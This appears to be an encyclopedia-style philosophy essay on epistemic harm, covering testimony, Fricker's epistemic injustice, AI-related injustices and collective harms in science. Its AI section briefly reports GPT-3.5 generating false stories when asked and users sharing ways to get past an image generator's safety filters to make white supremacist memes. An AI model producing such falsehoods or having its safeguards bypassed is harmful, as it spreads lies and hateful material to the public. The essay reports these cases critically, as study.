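# Epistemic harm: how lost trust and benevolence damage collective inquiry

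## How people depend on one another for what they know

Epistemic harm is harm to people's ability to know, understand and find things out. A lie can cause it, and so can the loss of an archive or the closure of a town's only newspaper. Philosophers disagree about what the harm consists of and who can suffer it. Some look only at individuals, while others hold that a research community or a public institution can suffer it too. The subject falls within social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from one another.

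### Testimony and epistemic dependence

A patient with high blood pressure takes a drug because a doctor says it lowers the risk of a stroke. The doctor relies on trials that other people ran, on patients the doctor never met, and those people left the statistics to colleagues with different training. No one involved has checked all the evidence. Still, the patient seems to know that the drug works, and would be foolish to stop taking it for lack of first-hand proof.

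What the doctor tells the patient is testimony, which in philosophy means anything that one person tells another, in speech or writing, as a source of belief. A journal article is testimony as much as a statement in court is. The patient is also in a state of epistemic dependence, relying on other people for beliefs one cannot check oneself. The patient hopes to get an epistemic good from the doctor, meaning one of the things inquiry aims at, such as true belief, knowledge, justification (having good reasons for what one believes) or understanding.

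A person can know something without understanding it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, someone knows that a dishwasher is broken but doesn't understand it well enough to fix it. A patient who believes the doctor learns something new, as Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* points out, but when the stakes are high people often also want to understand why it is so.

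Testimony can seem a weak basis for knowledge because speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* examines what reason a hearer then has to take a speaker's word. The founders of modern science were suspicious of testimony, and the British Royal Society took as its motto *nullius in verba*, roughly "take no one's word for it". In the eighteenth century, David Hume answered that people learn from experience when reports tend to match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people have a right to believe what others tell them without first gathering such evidence.

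### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that nobody can gather the evidence for everything they believe. He believed, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he didn't have the evidence for either. A person might be able to gather the evidence for any one such belief but not for all of them, and in some cases would lack the talent to follow the evidence even if someone else presented it.

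Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it. Suppose a cancer researcher tells a layperson that laetrile, a substance once promoted as a cancer treatment, does not cure cancer. The layperson has never seen the studies, but can rationally believe the claim given good reasons to think that the researcher has good reasons for it. The layperson's reasons are odd because they concern the researcher and do not strengthen the case against laetrile. A critic could reply that an expert's word is evidence. Hardwig answers that it matters little whether we call it evidence, as long as we grant that the layperson's reasons depend on the researcher's.

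Hardwig concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational. A patient can ask other doctors which cardiologist is best, but then depends on those doctors too. A patient who instead reads up and makes a home diagnosis will usually do worse than even a mediocre doctor. The one large exception is that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter much more to laypeople, who are less able to check the argument and so must rely more on the expert's good faith, than to fellow experts, who can test the argument themselves and will find out a biased colleague in time.

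Scientists also rely on one another for evidence they do not hold themselves, as Hardwig's main example is meant to show. It is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reported a measurement of short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different regions divided up more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events of interest and ended with 47 that counted. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the work. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own article was produced. They were experimentalists, so none of them could make the revisions to theory that the result might require.

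In a simplified case, one member of a group, A, establishes a fact m, and another, B, establishes n. C has not checked m but knows that A knows it, and works out that o follows from it. D accepts n from B and o from C, and sees that together they imply p. E hears p from D. If there is no other way to establish p, nobody has all the evidence for it. Either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or only the group knows p. In 1985 Hardwig left the reader to choose between these, but he would not take seriously the option that most of modern science fails to be knowledge.

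In a second paper, from 1991, Hardwig asked what makes it rational to believe that a colleague has good reasons. The answer, as Rolin puts it in *Trust in Science*, a survey of the debate, is that the reliability of the hearer's belief depends on the reliability of the speaker's character. The speaker must be honest, competent and conscientious, and must be able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Even competence depends partly on character, since staying current in a field takes discipline and persistence.

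Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, found a gap between this conclusion and the principle that is supposed to support it. For knowledge, the principle is that if A knows that B knows p, then A knows p. This holds because whatever anyone knows is true, so a person who knows that B knows p can normally infer p. But that inference does not involve trust. If each person in a chain *knows* that the next has done the work, the chain depends on knowledge instead. On Kappel's reading, Hardwig really had in mind a case in which the members lack enough evidence that the others did their part, and merely have no sign that they did not. That case is much closer to the 99 physicists, and in it the members have to rely on trust. Kappel thinks that such trust can still yield knowledge if it is selective, and if the person who has it would drop the belief when warning signs appeared.

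### Whether character is needed

Rolin concludes that scientists' character and institutions supplement each other, which seems right. A patient cannot judge the character of a distant trial team and has to rely on the institutions around it. If fraud ends careers, even a selfish scientist has a reason to report honestly, and colleagues can rely on the system without judging the person. But Hardwig, as Rolin quotes him, replied that there are no "people-proof" institutions. Karen Frost-Arnold describes some of their limits in *Moral trust & scientific collaboration*. Reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but do not audit each stage of the research. Universities and journals can often punish misconduct only locally. Heavier monitoring may also backfire, because some scientists see it as disrespectful and stop trying to deserve confidence.

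From here on, reliance means acting on the expectation that a person or thing will perform, without assuming anything about its motives. Trust means relying on someone while also expecting something of them, such as goodwill or commitment, so that a failure can be a betrayal and not just a disappointment.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, distinguishes trust from reliance differently and uses the distinction against Hardwig. Machery holds that to trust colleagues is to assume that they *do* have good reasons for what they report, while to rely on them is to assume only that they *can* have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager puts the best hitters in the line-up without assuming that any one swing will succeed, since even they miss more often than they hit. Machery argues that scientists could treat each other's reports in this way, and that a laboratory head who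 has caught a junior colleague inventing data can carry on without regaining the trust they had before. This shows that research could continue without trust in Machery's sense. But someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it *might* be true, and a person who does not believe p does not know p. The physicists could still publish, but it would be hard to say that any of them knew the result. Character also still matters to some extent, since Machery's scientist needs real signs that a colleague is competent and is trying to get things right.

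There is less evidence that trust makes teams work better than the philosophy might suggest. *Trust, conflict and performance in scientific collaborations* (2001), which covers 53 collaborations in physics and related sciences, reports no relationship between trust and performance, although projects with more trust had less conflict. Hardwig's claim is about whether members have good reason to believe the joint result, not how well the project performs. But the finding is a reason not to assume that more trust always means better science. Rolin gives another reason in *Gender and Trust in Science* (2002), which is that the people who seem credible may not be the ones who deserve to be believed. Prejudice is one cause of this mismatch, and philosophers discuss it as epistemic injustice.

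### Harm and wrong

Harming someone means making them worse off, while wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to them. Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, use two cases to show that either can occur without the other. In the first, which comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, a trespasser crosses someone's land and leaves without damaging anything. The trespasser has wronged the owner by violating their rights, but the owner is no worse off. In the second, a restaurant opens near a rival and drives it out of business by serving better food at lower prices. Losing a livelihood seriously harms the rival's owner, but nobody has wronged them. Lawyers have long called this kind of loss *damnum absque injuria*, and Gordon (1984), in *Note on Singer's The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence*, observes that the most obvious examples are economic.

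Both cases have counterparts in matters of knowledge. A researcher who publishes a careful but mistaken study leaves readers with a false belief, yet may have breached no duty to them. A liar whom nobody believes has breached a duty, but may not have changed what anyone knows.

"Worse off" needs a point of comparison. Dunne and Kotsonis word it as a comparison with the victim's earlier condition, but for knowledge it is better to compare with how things would otherwise have been. Suppose a drug company hides a trial that went badly. Doctors know as much as they did the day before, so a before-and-after comparison shows no loss. But they know less than they would have if the company had published the trial, and that is the loss that matters to their patients.

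It is less clear whether ignorance harms a person who does not mind being ignorant. Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, treats harm as the invasion of an interest, and people have an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. They have an interest in their health whether or not they care about it. Other interests exist only because a person has made something a lasting goal, and Feinberg concludes that corrupting people's character harms them only if they already had a stake in being good. A falsehood about a distant galaxy would harm an astronomer whether knowledge is like health or like character, but it would harm an indifferent neighbour only if knowledge is like health. Much of the disagreement about epistemic harm comes from which comparison people accept.

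### Mill and Clifford on shared knowledge

The idea that private conduct can damage what everyone knows is much older than the term "epistemic harm". In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that silencing an opinion harms everyone, including people not yet born, and harms those who reject the opinion even more than those who hold it. If the opinion is true, its opponents lose the chance to correct an error. If it is false, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from having to defend it, and their own view becomes a dogma they repeat without understanding. Mill believed that social disapproval did more than the law to make people in the England of his day hide what they thought.

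William Kingdon Clifford, a mathematician, was concerned with people who believe carelessly rather than those who silence others. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who stifles well-founded doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford insists that the owner would be just as guilty had the ship arrived safely, so a person can do wrong without causing harm. But he also thought that careless belief does harm whatever becomes of the ship. Although any single false belief may do little damage, the greater danger is that a society becomes credulous and loses the habit of testing what it hears.

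Clifford also described how the damage spreads. A person who does not care whether a pleasing story is true teaches others not to care about telling that person the truth, and ends up surrounded by flatterers and cheats. In Clifford's view, people tell each other the truth when each respects it in their own mind and in the other's. Clifford offered no evidence that carelessness spreads this way, though such a claim needs evidence.

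Clifford allowed people to accept another's word when they have reasonable grounds to think that the speaker knows the matter and is speaking honestly, although his most famous sentence, which condemns all belief on insufficient evidence, sounds like the Royal Society's motto. His view is very nearly the principle that Hardwig stated a century later. Both philosophers make one person's knowledge depend on another's competence and honesty, but Clifford adds that the listener must care enough about the truth to give the speaker a reason to be honest.

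So the patient needs more from other people than correct statements about a drug. Someone has to run the trial honestly, someone else has to be willing to challenge it, and the doctor has to care whether the patient ends up believing something true. Much of this could weaken for years before the patient was told anything false. What is damaged when inquirers stop trusting one another, or stop caring whether others learn the truth?

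## Epistemic harm as a wrong done to a person as a knower

Epistemic harm can fall on the person whose word others refuse to accept. The philosopher Miranda Fricker gave the best-known account of this harm in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), where she argued that some injustices wrong people specifically as knowers, whatever other harm they may do. The two kinds she described are testimonial injustice, which concerns whom people believe, and hermeneutical injustice, which concerns whose experiences people have the concepts to understand.

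### Testimonial injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of Fricker's examples, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells, comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Dickie Greenleaf has disappeared, and his fiancée, Marge Sherwood, suspects Tom Ripley because Ripley has the rings that Dickie told her he would never take off. She has good evidence and is right, but Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition.

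An honest mistake about a speaker is not a testimonial injustice. Fricker borrows the case of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are poor at abstract thought. Nothing in his surroundings counts against the belief, so he is not irrational. At university he studies beside very capable women, and if he still holds the belief, he is resisting the evidence. For Fricker, the prejudice behind the central cases of testimonial injustice involves such resistance and some ill feeling towards the group.

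Fricker argues that disbelieving someone out of prejudice harms them as a knower, because sharing what one knows is part of the ability to reason, which is central to human worth. She calls the primary harm being "degraded qua knower" (*qua* means "as") and thinks it also implies that the speaker is less than fully human. The hearer stops regarding the speaker as an informant, who tells people things, and regards them as a mere source of information. Dunne and Kotsonis compare this to reading a tree's age from its growth rings.

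Secondary harms are further consequences, and some are practical, as when a prejudiced jury convicts an innocent defendant or an employer decides that a woman lacks the judgement to be a manager. Others are epistemic. A person whom others keep disbelieving may lose confidence in a true, well-founded belief and so stop knowing it. In time they may lose confidence in their own intellect and give up views too easily. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* (2025) draws on research into labour-market discrimination to describe how low credibility can become self-fulfilling and wear down people's trust in themselves. Something like this happens to Marge, whom Greenleaf treats as hysterical until his low opinion of her seems correct.

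If we drop the primary harm and count only the consequences, we can miss the injustice. *Against Epistemic Harm* (Meluvor, 2025) retells a case from the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer in which a lifeguard warns a swimmer about a shark. The swimmer ignores the warning out of prejudice against the lifeguard, goes into the water, and dies. All the practical loss falls on the swimmer, yet the lifeguard is the one who suffered an injustice.

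Philosophers who accept that there is a primary harm disagree about what it is. Matthew Congdon discusses a man held for seven years at Guantanamo Bay. Because the man was Muslim, his captors refused to believe that he knew nothing about a bomb plot. They thought he was an informant who was holding something back, so they were not treating him as an object like a tree. Gaile Pohlhaus suggests instead that prejudiced hearers treat a speaker as a lesser version of themselves, and listen only while what the speaker says fits their own view of the world. This account describes the captors better, and it keeps Fricker's main point that the insult is to someone's standing as a knower.

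### Hermeneutical injustice

Sometimes nobody has the concept a person needs to understand what is happening to them. Carmita Wood worked at Cornell University in the 1970s and left because of what people now call sexual harassment, a term that did not exist yet. She could not make full sense of her experience or state her reason for leaving, which was part of why Cornell denied her compensation. Women who met to compare their experiences later developed the concept, which let them explain what had happened and act to stop it.

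Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, where "hermeneutical" means "relating to interpretation". She describes it as "purely structural", since no individual commits it. The gap exists because some groups have had less say than others in forming the concepts that everyone uses. A harasser also lacked the concept of harassment, but he did not need it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a state that offers free health care but no dental care. Everyone has the same gap in coverage, but it harms only people who cannot afford a dentist.

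Ignorance alone is not an injustice. Meluvor points out that people who fell ill before the discovery of germs also lacked the concepts to understand what was happening to them, but that was because science had not got that far. Postpartum depression is a harder case, since doctors had not recognised it as an illness, but women also had little influence over what doctors took seriously. A woman who tried to describe it could suffer both injustices at once. She lacked the words, and her husband or doctor might dismiss what she did manage to say because she was a woman.

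### Wrong without harm, and harm without wrong

Fricker seems to assume that everyone who suffers a testimonial injustice also suffers the primary harm. Dunne and Kotsonis disagree, arguing that within epistemic injustice a person can suffer the wrong without the harm, but not the harm without the wrong.

To support the first half of this claim, Dunne and Kotsonis imagine a woman from a marginalised group who has severe scoliosis, a curvature of the spine, and arrives in hospital after a car accident. A white, heterosexual, middle-aged male consultant tells her that she needs spinal fusion. She thinks that men like him should never be trusted, so she gives his opinion little weight and refuses the operation. Her prejudice wrongs him as a giver of knowledge. But the prejudice is not widespread, his colleagues and other patients still believe him, and he can inquire and teach as well as before.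 Since a harm has to leave someone worse off, they conclude that he has suffered no epistemic harm. One objection is that the patient has still objectified him. They reply that this is the wrong itself, not a harm that results from it.

The example is flawed because the patient also had a good reason to refuse. She knew from experience that the pain after fusion would not be worth it, so it is hard to tell how much the prejudice mattered. The paper has a cleaner case, in which a client ignores an experienced counsellor's advice on breathing techniques only because he is a man who trained outside Europe. It also extends the first example so that the consultant's efforts to persuade the patient win him a promotion, and people listen to him more than ever. This adds little, since a later gain can outweigh a loss without showing that there was no loss.

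Meluvor makes a more serious objection. Fricker defines the primary harm as objectification, and a patient can objectify a doctor whatever the doctor's rank. On her terms the consultant has suffered the harm, and Dunne and Kotsonis avoid this conclusion only by replacing her idea of harm with another. Meluvor is right about this, but their idea is closer to what people normally mean by harm. The consultant has lost no knowledge and no means of getting it. If harm means being worse off, the example succeeds, and what Fricker calls the primary harm is better described as a wrong. Other cases support this. Luzzi (2023) examines testimonial injustices in which the hearer gives the speaker exactly the credibility that is due, and Meluvor imagines a student who asks a Japanese American classmate for study advice only because of a stereotype about Asians. The classmate receives too much credibility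 and has lost nothing, but still has grounds for complaint.

The second half of the claim, that a harm can occur without a wrong, is weaker. Dunne and Kotsonis test it with the case of Meera, who is proud of her nationality and volunteers to speak for her compatriots. Her audience can then see her only as a representative, which limits what she can contribute. Although nobody forced the role on her, Dunne and Kotsonis conclude that she has still been wronged, because her audience treats her as interchangeable with others. They think this holds whether the audience wronged her or she wronged herself by taking the role. They doubt that any case would show a harm without a wrong, because Fricker's definition of epistemic injustice ties the harm to a wrong.

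Fricker herself describes an epistemic harm that involves no wrong. Matilda has told so many lies that people rightly stop believing her. They do her the primary harm by treating her as less than an informant, but they don't wrong her. Dunne and Kotsonis could answer that Matilda falls outside their topic because she is not a victim of injustice. But then their conclusion is close to true by definition, since an injustice is already a wrong and any harm found among injustices will come with one. It doesn't follow that epistemic harm in general requires a wrong, and the honest researcher whose careful study turns out to be mistaken is still a counterexample.

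### Hearers who cannot reasonably trust

Fricker's cases mostly involve people who have something to tell. Grasswick (2018), in *Understanding Epistemic Trust Injustices and Their Harms*, turns to people who need to learn from others. She argues that members of a marginalised community suffer an "epistemic trust injustice" when scientists produce powerful knowledge in isolation from them, and when the social conditions that would let them trust science responsibly are missing.

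This adds to Hardwig's argument, because whether a layperson has good reasons to believe an expert depends partly on how experts have behaved. Grasswick cites the case of the Havasupai, a Native American people in Arizona who went to court over research on blood their members had given. The dispute left other Native Americans wary of genetic research. She also cites work on the neglect of women's health in American medicine. Suppose a woman is told that a drug works, but the trials enrolled only men. The claim may well be true of her too, but she can either believe it without good reason or doubt it and perhaps miss a treatment that would have helped.

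The woman in this situation lacks a reasonable way to use what others know, even if nobody disbelieves her or denies her a concept. This harms her in the ordinary sense that she ends up with less knowledge than she could have had. It also wrongs her if the researchers owed her community better treatment. Grasswick's account therefore does not depend on objectification, and it explains why telling such a community to trust science more would be the wrong remedy.

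### Epistemic injustice and AI systems

In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) apply Fricker's ideas to systems that produce text and images. They describe four kinds of injustice, two testimonial and two hermeneutical.

In *amplified testimonial injustice*, a system repeats prejudiced claims from its training data. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, gave GPT-3.5 100 requests for false stories, and the model produced false stories in response to 80 of them. One repeated the lie that grieving families of victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were paid actors. In *manipulative testimonial injustice*, people deliberately use a system to discredit others. For instance, users of the message board 4chan shared instructions for bypassing the safety filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make white supremacist memes.

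*Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a system misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural knowledge to portray them. In 2023, a blogger noticed that the image generator Midjourney had given Native Americans and Japanese warriors the same broad American smile in imagined group selfies from the past. *Hermeneutical access injustice* is unequal access to information. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, it gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and lower in Hebrew than in Arabic.

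Companies have since replaced the models in all these examples, so the figures don't show how current systems behave. The examples also vary in how well they fit the theory. The NewsGuard testers asked for falsehoods, and Kay and colleagues grant that the exercise was a simulation, not an actual injustice. The airstrike case involves real differences in what people would learn, but those people lacked a fact, not a concept. This looks more like an unfair distribution of information, which Fricker at first excluded from epistemic injustice, although Dunne and Kotsonis note that she later softened her position.

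Another difficulty is that a language model bears no ill will towards any group. Kay and colleagues locate the prejudice in the training data or in the person giving the instructions. They add that the injustice occurs only if people give the system too much credibility and believe it over the person it contradicts. That seems right, but the size of the problem then depends on how much users believe these systems, which none of the four examples measures.

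Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, adds a kind called generative hermeneutical erasure. Carmita Wood needed a concept that did not yet exist, whereas Mollema is concerned with concepts that a community already has and could lose because AI systems trained mostly on Western material explain everything in Western terms. The Akan people of Ghana, for example, use the word *okra* for what gives life to the body and *sunsum* for a principle that activates a person. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT questions such as what gives life to the body and what drives a person, and reports that no answer used these ideas. The model could define the words if asked, but Mollema argues that it does not use the ideas by default, and that people who rely on it for tutoring and everyday questions may gradually stop using them too.

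One objection is that cultures overlap; everyone, for example, takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. Mollema answers that these systems reinforce the overlap, while whatever is peculiar to one culture becomes rarer. This is a reasonable answer, but the evidence for erasure is thin. Asking a chatbot a few questions shows which ideas it leaves out, but finding out whether any Akan speaker has lost one would require following users over several years. Mollema's other example is the Chinese model DeepSeek, which refused to answer when reporters asked who the dissident artist Ai Weiwei was. That looks more like deliberate censorship than the effect of unbalanced training data.

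### When trust moves from people to machines

People can also lose standing as knowers when others shift their trust from them to AI systems. *When Trust is Zero Sum* (Malone, Afroogh et al., 2024) argues that this can harm workers even if they keep their jobs. When a doctor and a program recommend different treatments, the patient can often follow only one, so trusting the program means trusting the doctor less. An employer might then require staff to consult the system, or reach agreement with it, before they act. The staff still have work, but they are no longer treated as experts who can decide for themselves and answer for the result.

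Malone and colleagues call this an epistemic harm, and reserve the word "injustice" for cases where identity prejudice determines who suffers it. Suppose patients can choose between a male doctor, a female doctor and an AI system, all trustworthy. If patients rate female doctors below male ones, they may rank the system between the two, and then it will replace only the women. A hospital could produce a similar pattern by letting doctors use their own judgement while requiring nurses to defer to a machine.

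The argument about prejudice is convincing, but it is less clear that a worker suffers an *epistemic* harm whenever trust moves to a machine. If the machine is more accurate, patients who follow it are better off, and the doctor is in much the same position as the restaurant owner whose rival served better food. The doctor has lost influence and perhaps a sense of purpose. These losses are serious, but the doctor has not necessarily lost any knowledge. The case for epistemic harm is stronger if doctors lose skills through lack of practice, or if patients overrate the machine. Malone and colleagues point out that a widespread belief that AI is superior is enough to do damage, whether or not it is true.

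Their remedy is "adversarial collaboration". The doctor makes a diagnosis, the system looks for counter-evidence or argues for an alternative, and the doctor then makes the final judgement. They accept that this won't suit every case, because getting the right answer matters more than the doctor's standing when the question is whether a tumour is cancerous. They think the design fits better when little depends on accuracy, as with a radio DJ choosing dance music, or when the worker has information that the system lacks, such as whether a patient will be able to keep to a treatment plan.

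*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* extends the worry to "knowledge intermediaries", such as journalists and podcasters, who carry information from experts to the public. It criticizes using AI to decide at scale what counts as misinformation. The system's designers can know that it has picked out real misinformation only if they know that its method is reliable, but they can know that the method is reliable only if they know that it has picked out real misinformation. Public argument is one way to find the mistakes, and heavy automated removal would reduce it. Human intermediaries can also find out why a false claim about vaccines appeals to a particular audience and answer it in terms that audience accepts.

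The paper argues that automated moderation risks weakening public debate, but it does not measure whether this has happened. It also concedes that bad intermediaries can win an audience's trust by the same methods as good ones. Still, the harm it describes does not fit easily into Fricker's account. A moderation system can cause this harm without treating anyone as less credible because of who they are, and the main loss is to the public, who hear fewer of the arguments.

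### Losses without a prejudice or a particular victim

The same difficulty arises outside AI. The drug company that hides a bad trial need not be prejudiced against anyone. It harms doctors and patients of every kind, though nobody has refused to believe them. Fricker recognises that a testimonial injustice can also deprive the hearer of knowledge and damage the wider system through which knowledge spreads, but she sets those harms aside to focus on the speaker. If epistemic harm were limited to what her account describes, it would exclude most of what the company did.

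Her defenders could point to hermeneutical injustice, which needs no prejudiced individual. This helps when there is no culprit, but it still requires one group to be worse placed than others, so it does not cover a loss that falls evenly on everyone. Stretching the account further risks counting disadvantages that are not injustices. In a 2026 paper, Arandjelović considers men who argue less well because they find the woman they are talking to attractive. Their disadvantage is predictable and linked to their sex, but she has not wronged them and they have suffered no injustice. Arandjelović concludes that an injustice requires a harm, something that makes it wrong, and someone or something accountable for it. Even hermeneutical injustice may not always meet these conditions.

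A better reply is that Fricker described one kind of injury and did not offer a complete theory of epistemic harm. Will Fleisher and Dunja Šešelja use a wider definition, under which any loss of knowledge or of the means to gain it can be an epistemic harm, and this easily covers the hidden trial. But it cannot replace Fricker's definition. Suppose two people fail to take in what Marge tells them about the rings, one because the room is noisy and the other because Marge is a woman. Both miss the same evidence, and Ripley gets away in either case, but Marge has reason to resent only the second person.

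## Epistemic harm as a loss of knowledge or of the means to it

If a listener misses Marge's evidence because the room is noisy, nobody has treated her unjustly, but the listener still ends up knowing less. This loss counts as epistemic harm in *Responsibility for Collective Epistemic Harms*, where Fleisher and Šešelja define it as harm that affects the epistemic status of a person, a group or an "epistemically important social system". Epistemic status means how well someone is doing by the standards of inquiry. Peer review could count as such a social system because many people rely on it to form beliefs.

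Fleisher and Šešelja also take harm to mean being left worse off, and they count it as epistemic if people lose something that inquiry aims at. Epistemic harm need not involve practical damage or the insult to a speaker that Fricker describes. An error in theoretical physics harms physicists as inquirers even if nobody builds anything that depends on it.

### What counts as being worse off

The definition does not specify what has epistemic value. Philosophers have proposed true belief, knowledge, understanding, solved problems and answers to interesting questions, and Fleisher and Šešelja want their account to work whichever of these is right. This is sensible up to a point, because people who disagree about the ultimate aim of inquiry can still agree that a fire in an archive is a loss.

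They illustrate the definition by combining veritism, the view that only true belief has epistemic value, with Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a method that tends to produce true beliefs. An epistemic harm then involves causing people to hold false beliefs or making their methods of forming beliefs less reliable, and those methods can be social. A drug company that hides a trial with bad results makes the medical literature less reliable, even if it never tells a lie. Doctors who rely on that literature are then using a worse method, even when they happen to prescribe the right drug.

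The choice of value matters when people gain one epistemic good and lose another. Suppose a school replaces its physics lessons with a list of correct answers, and the pupils memorise more truths than they learned before. They are better off if only true belief counts, but probably worse off if understanding counts. We therefore need a theory of value before we can use the definition to decide whether they were harmed.

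### Two scientific communities

In 1984 the archaeologists Margaret Conkey and Janet Spector alerted their colleagues to gender bias in the discipline. Researchers often started from sexist assumptions and largely ignored small-scale activities such as those of households, which led them to false conclusions about the human past. Fleisher and Šešelja count this as an epistemic harm to the archaeologists themselves, and anyone who learned about the past from them was worse off too.

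This is a harm even if archaeology was no better in earlier decades, because we are comparing it with the research archaeologists could have done at the time if they had paid attention to households. That comparison is fairly easy to make, since they were held back by their assumptions rather than by a missing instrument.

An archaeologist who noticed the bias could have avoided error by suspending judgement about the affected findings, but colleagues would have gone on producing biased evidence. Fleisher and Šešelja conclude that theories of responsible belief are incomplete, because a whole group can believe responsibly and still do nothing to stop the harm.

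Their other case is research on peptic ulcers. In the early twentieth century, researchers were investigating two possible causes, excess stomach acid and bacteria. The bacteria were hard to identify, and drugs that block acid relieved the symptoms, so the acid theory dominated and researchers abandoned the bacterial one. They had never disproved it, and the work on acid had not produced a lasting cure. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that turned out to be the main cause of the disease.

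Researchers and doctors were worse off for lacking the right explanation, and patients were worse off in a more obvious way. It is harder to say how much they lost because the theory was dropped. If nobody could have found the bacterium with the methods of the 1950s, dropping the theory made little difference to what people knew, but if a small team could have found it by 1960, the field lost about twenty years of knowledge. Fleisher and Šešelja argue that the theory was still worth pursuing, which shows that dropping it was a risk, but showing that it did harm also requires reason to think that continued work would have succeeded sooner. A reliabilist could instead answer that a field pursuing two theories may have a better method than a field pursuing one, whatever either field finds.

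### Harms that only a group can prevent

Fleisher and Šešelja call an epistemic harm collective when only the joint effort of several people can prevent it. For example, no single archaeologist could have removed the bias from the discipline, nor could one doctor alone have kept the bacterial theory alive.

Responsibility for such harms is hard to assign. People are normally responsible for failing to prevent something only if they can respond to reasons, were able to prevent it, could have known about it and have no excuse. A single archaeologist could not have prevented the bias. Archaeologists together might have, but a loose collection of people cannot deliberate or decide as a group.

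Fleisher and Šešelja adapt a solution from the philosopher Frank Hindriks. They explain it with a case in which three parents are on a beach and the wind is sweeping twelve children out to sea. Each parent has time to save only one child by swimming, but two of them could take out a boat together and save all twelve. No parent can have a duty to save all the children alone, but each can point out the boat and try to get the others to help. Once two of them have agreed to use it, they can save everyone, so they acquire a duty to do so.

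The "epistemic duty to join forces" has the same two stages. Individuals must first tell others about the threatened harm, say they are willing to help prevent it, and encourage others to do the same. They must also be open to colleagues who approach them. If enough people do this, they form a mobilised group, which then has a duty to prevent the harm. If too few do, the group's duty never arises, and those who made no effort are to blame only for not trying.

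Suppose, in a variation on the ulcer case, it is clear that the bacterial theory will soon disappear because all the recent grants, publications and doctoral projects have gone to supporters of the acid theory. Each researcher should try to persuade the others to save it. In one version, they agree and create new grants for bacterial research, which fulfils both duties. In another, they agree but argue for so long about how to award the grants that the research dies anyway. This second community has done better than the real one because its members recognised the problem and organised. But it has also failed in a way that the real one did not, because it was able to save the theory and didn't.

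Fleisher and Šešelja argue that the duty need not interfere with scientists' freedom to choose their own research, because people can have a duty that no institution should enforce, and a grant scheme doesn't order anyone to study bacteria. They also allow that the duty can conflict with other duties. For example, a researcher with funding for work on acid may have good reason to continue it. Whether communities that followed the duty would learn more is an empirical question, which they leave to future studies and computer models.

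Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, objects that the account leaves out scientists' social responsibility to direct research towards what society needs. He also argues that it neglects the differences between scientists. The parents on the beach all see the danger, but members of a large discipline know different amounts about a neglected theory and have very different amounts of power. Politi asks whether the world-famous professor should mobilise the others, or the postdoctoral researcher who has to finish an article by the end of the month. In a very large group, each person may also think that their own effort will make no difference, and if everyone thinks so, the group never forms.

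Politi's complaint about social responsibility is weaker than his point about roles, since Fleisher and Šešelja set out to explain a different kind of duty and he sees no obvious obstacle to extending their account. They can answer part of the point about roles, because on their view a junior researcher who could not have known about the threat has no duty to act. But that answer does not cover a junior researcher who knows about the threat and has no influence.

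Politi's solution is to organise the group. In an example he takes from the philosopher Stephanie Collins, a swimmer is drowning and only one of five sunbathers, Laura, knows how to carry out a rescue. She gives each of the others a task. Politi thinks research teams should likewise assign some duties to particular members, while the rest check that those members do their job and step in if they don't. This suits a laboratory, which already has a head, but a whole discipline may have no one to assign duties. Someone would first have to persuade its members to organise, which is again the first stage of the duty to join forces.

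In *Epistemic Complicity*, Boult offers a way to hold individuals responsible that doesn't depend on mobilising anyone. He argues that people can share the blame for another person's or group's epistemic failing because they contributed to it, much as an accomplice shares the blame for a crime. A journal editor who had no firm view about ulcers but, out of habit, published only papers on acid might be responsible in this way, even if the editor's own beliefs were faultless.

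### Polluted surroundings

People outside a discipline can also suffer a collective epistemic harm, because they rely on the same sources and signals as everyone around them. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy discusses people who reject the expert consensus on climate change, evolution or vaccines although the evidence, or at least the fact that experts agree, is publicly available. Levy thinks these people mostly reason well from misleading evidence, while many writers blame biases and lazy thinking. Levy compares such people to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office, with no reason to doubt it, but gets lost because pranksters have tampered with it.

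Most people cannot assess climate models, so they look for signs of whom to believe. They give more weight to speakers who seem expert, to claims that several sources repeat, and to people who seem to share their values. Levy calls these signs higher-order evidence because they concern how reliable other evidence is and how other people have responded to it. Epistemic pollution is anything that makes these signs misleading, as when someone without expertise passes for an expert. Clifford believed that careless believers corrupt the society around them, and Levy adds that corrupted surroundings can mislead a careful believer.

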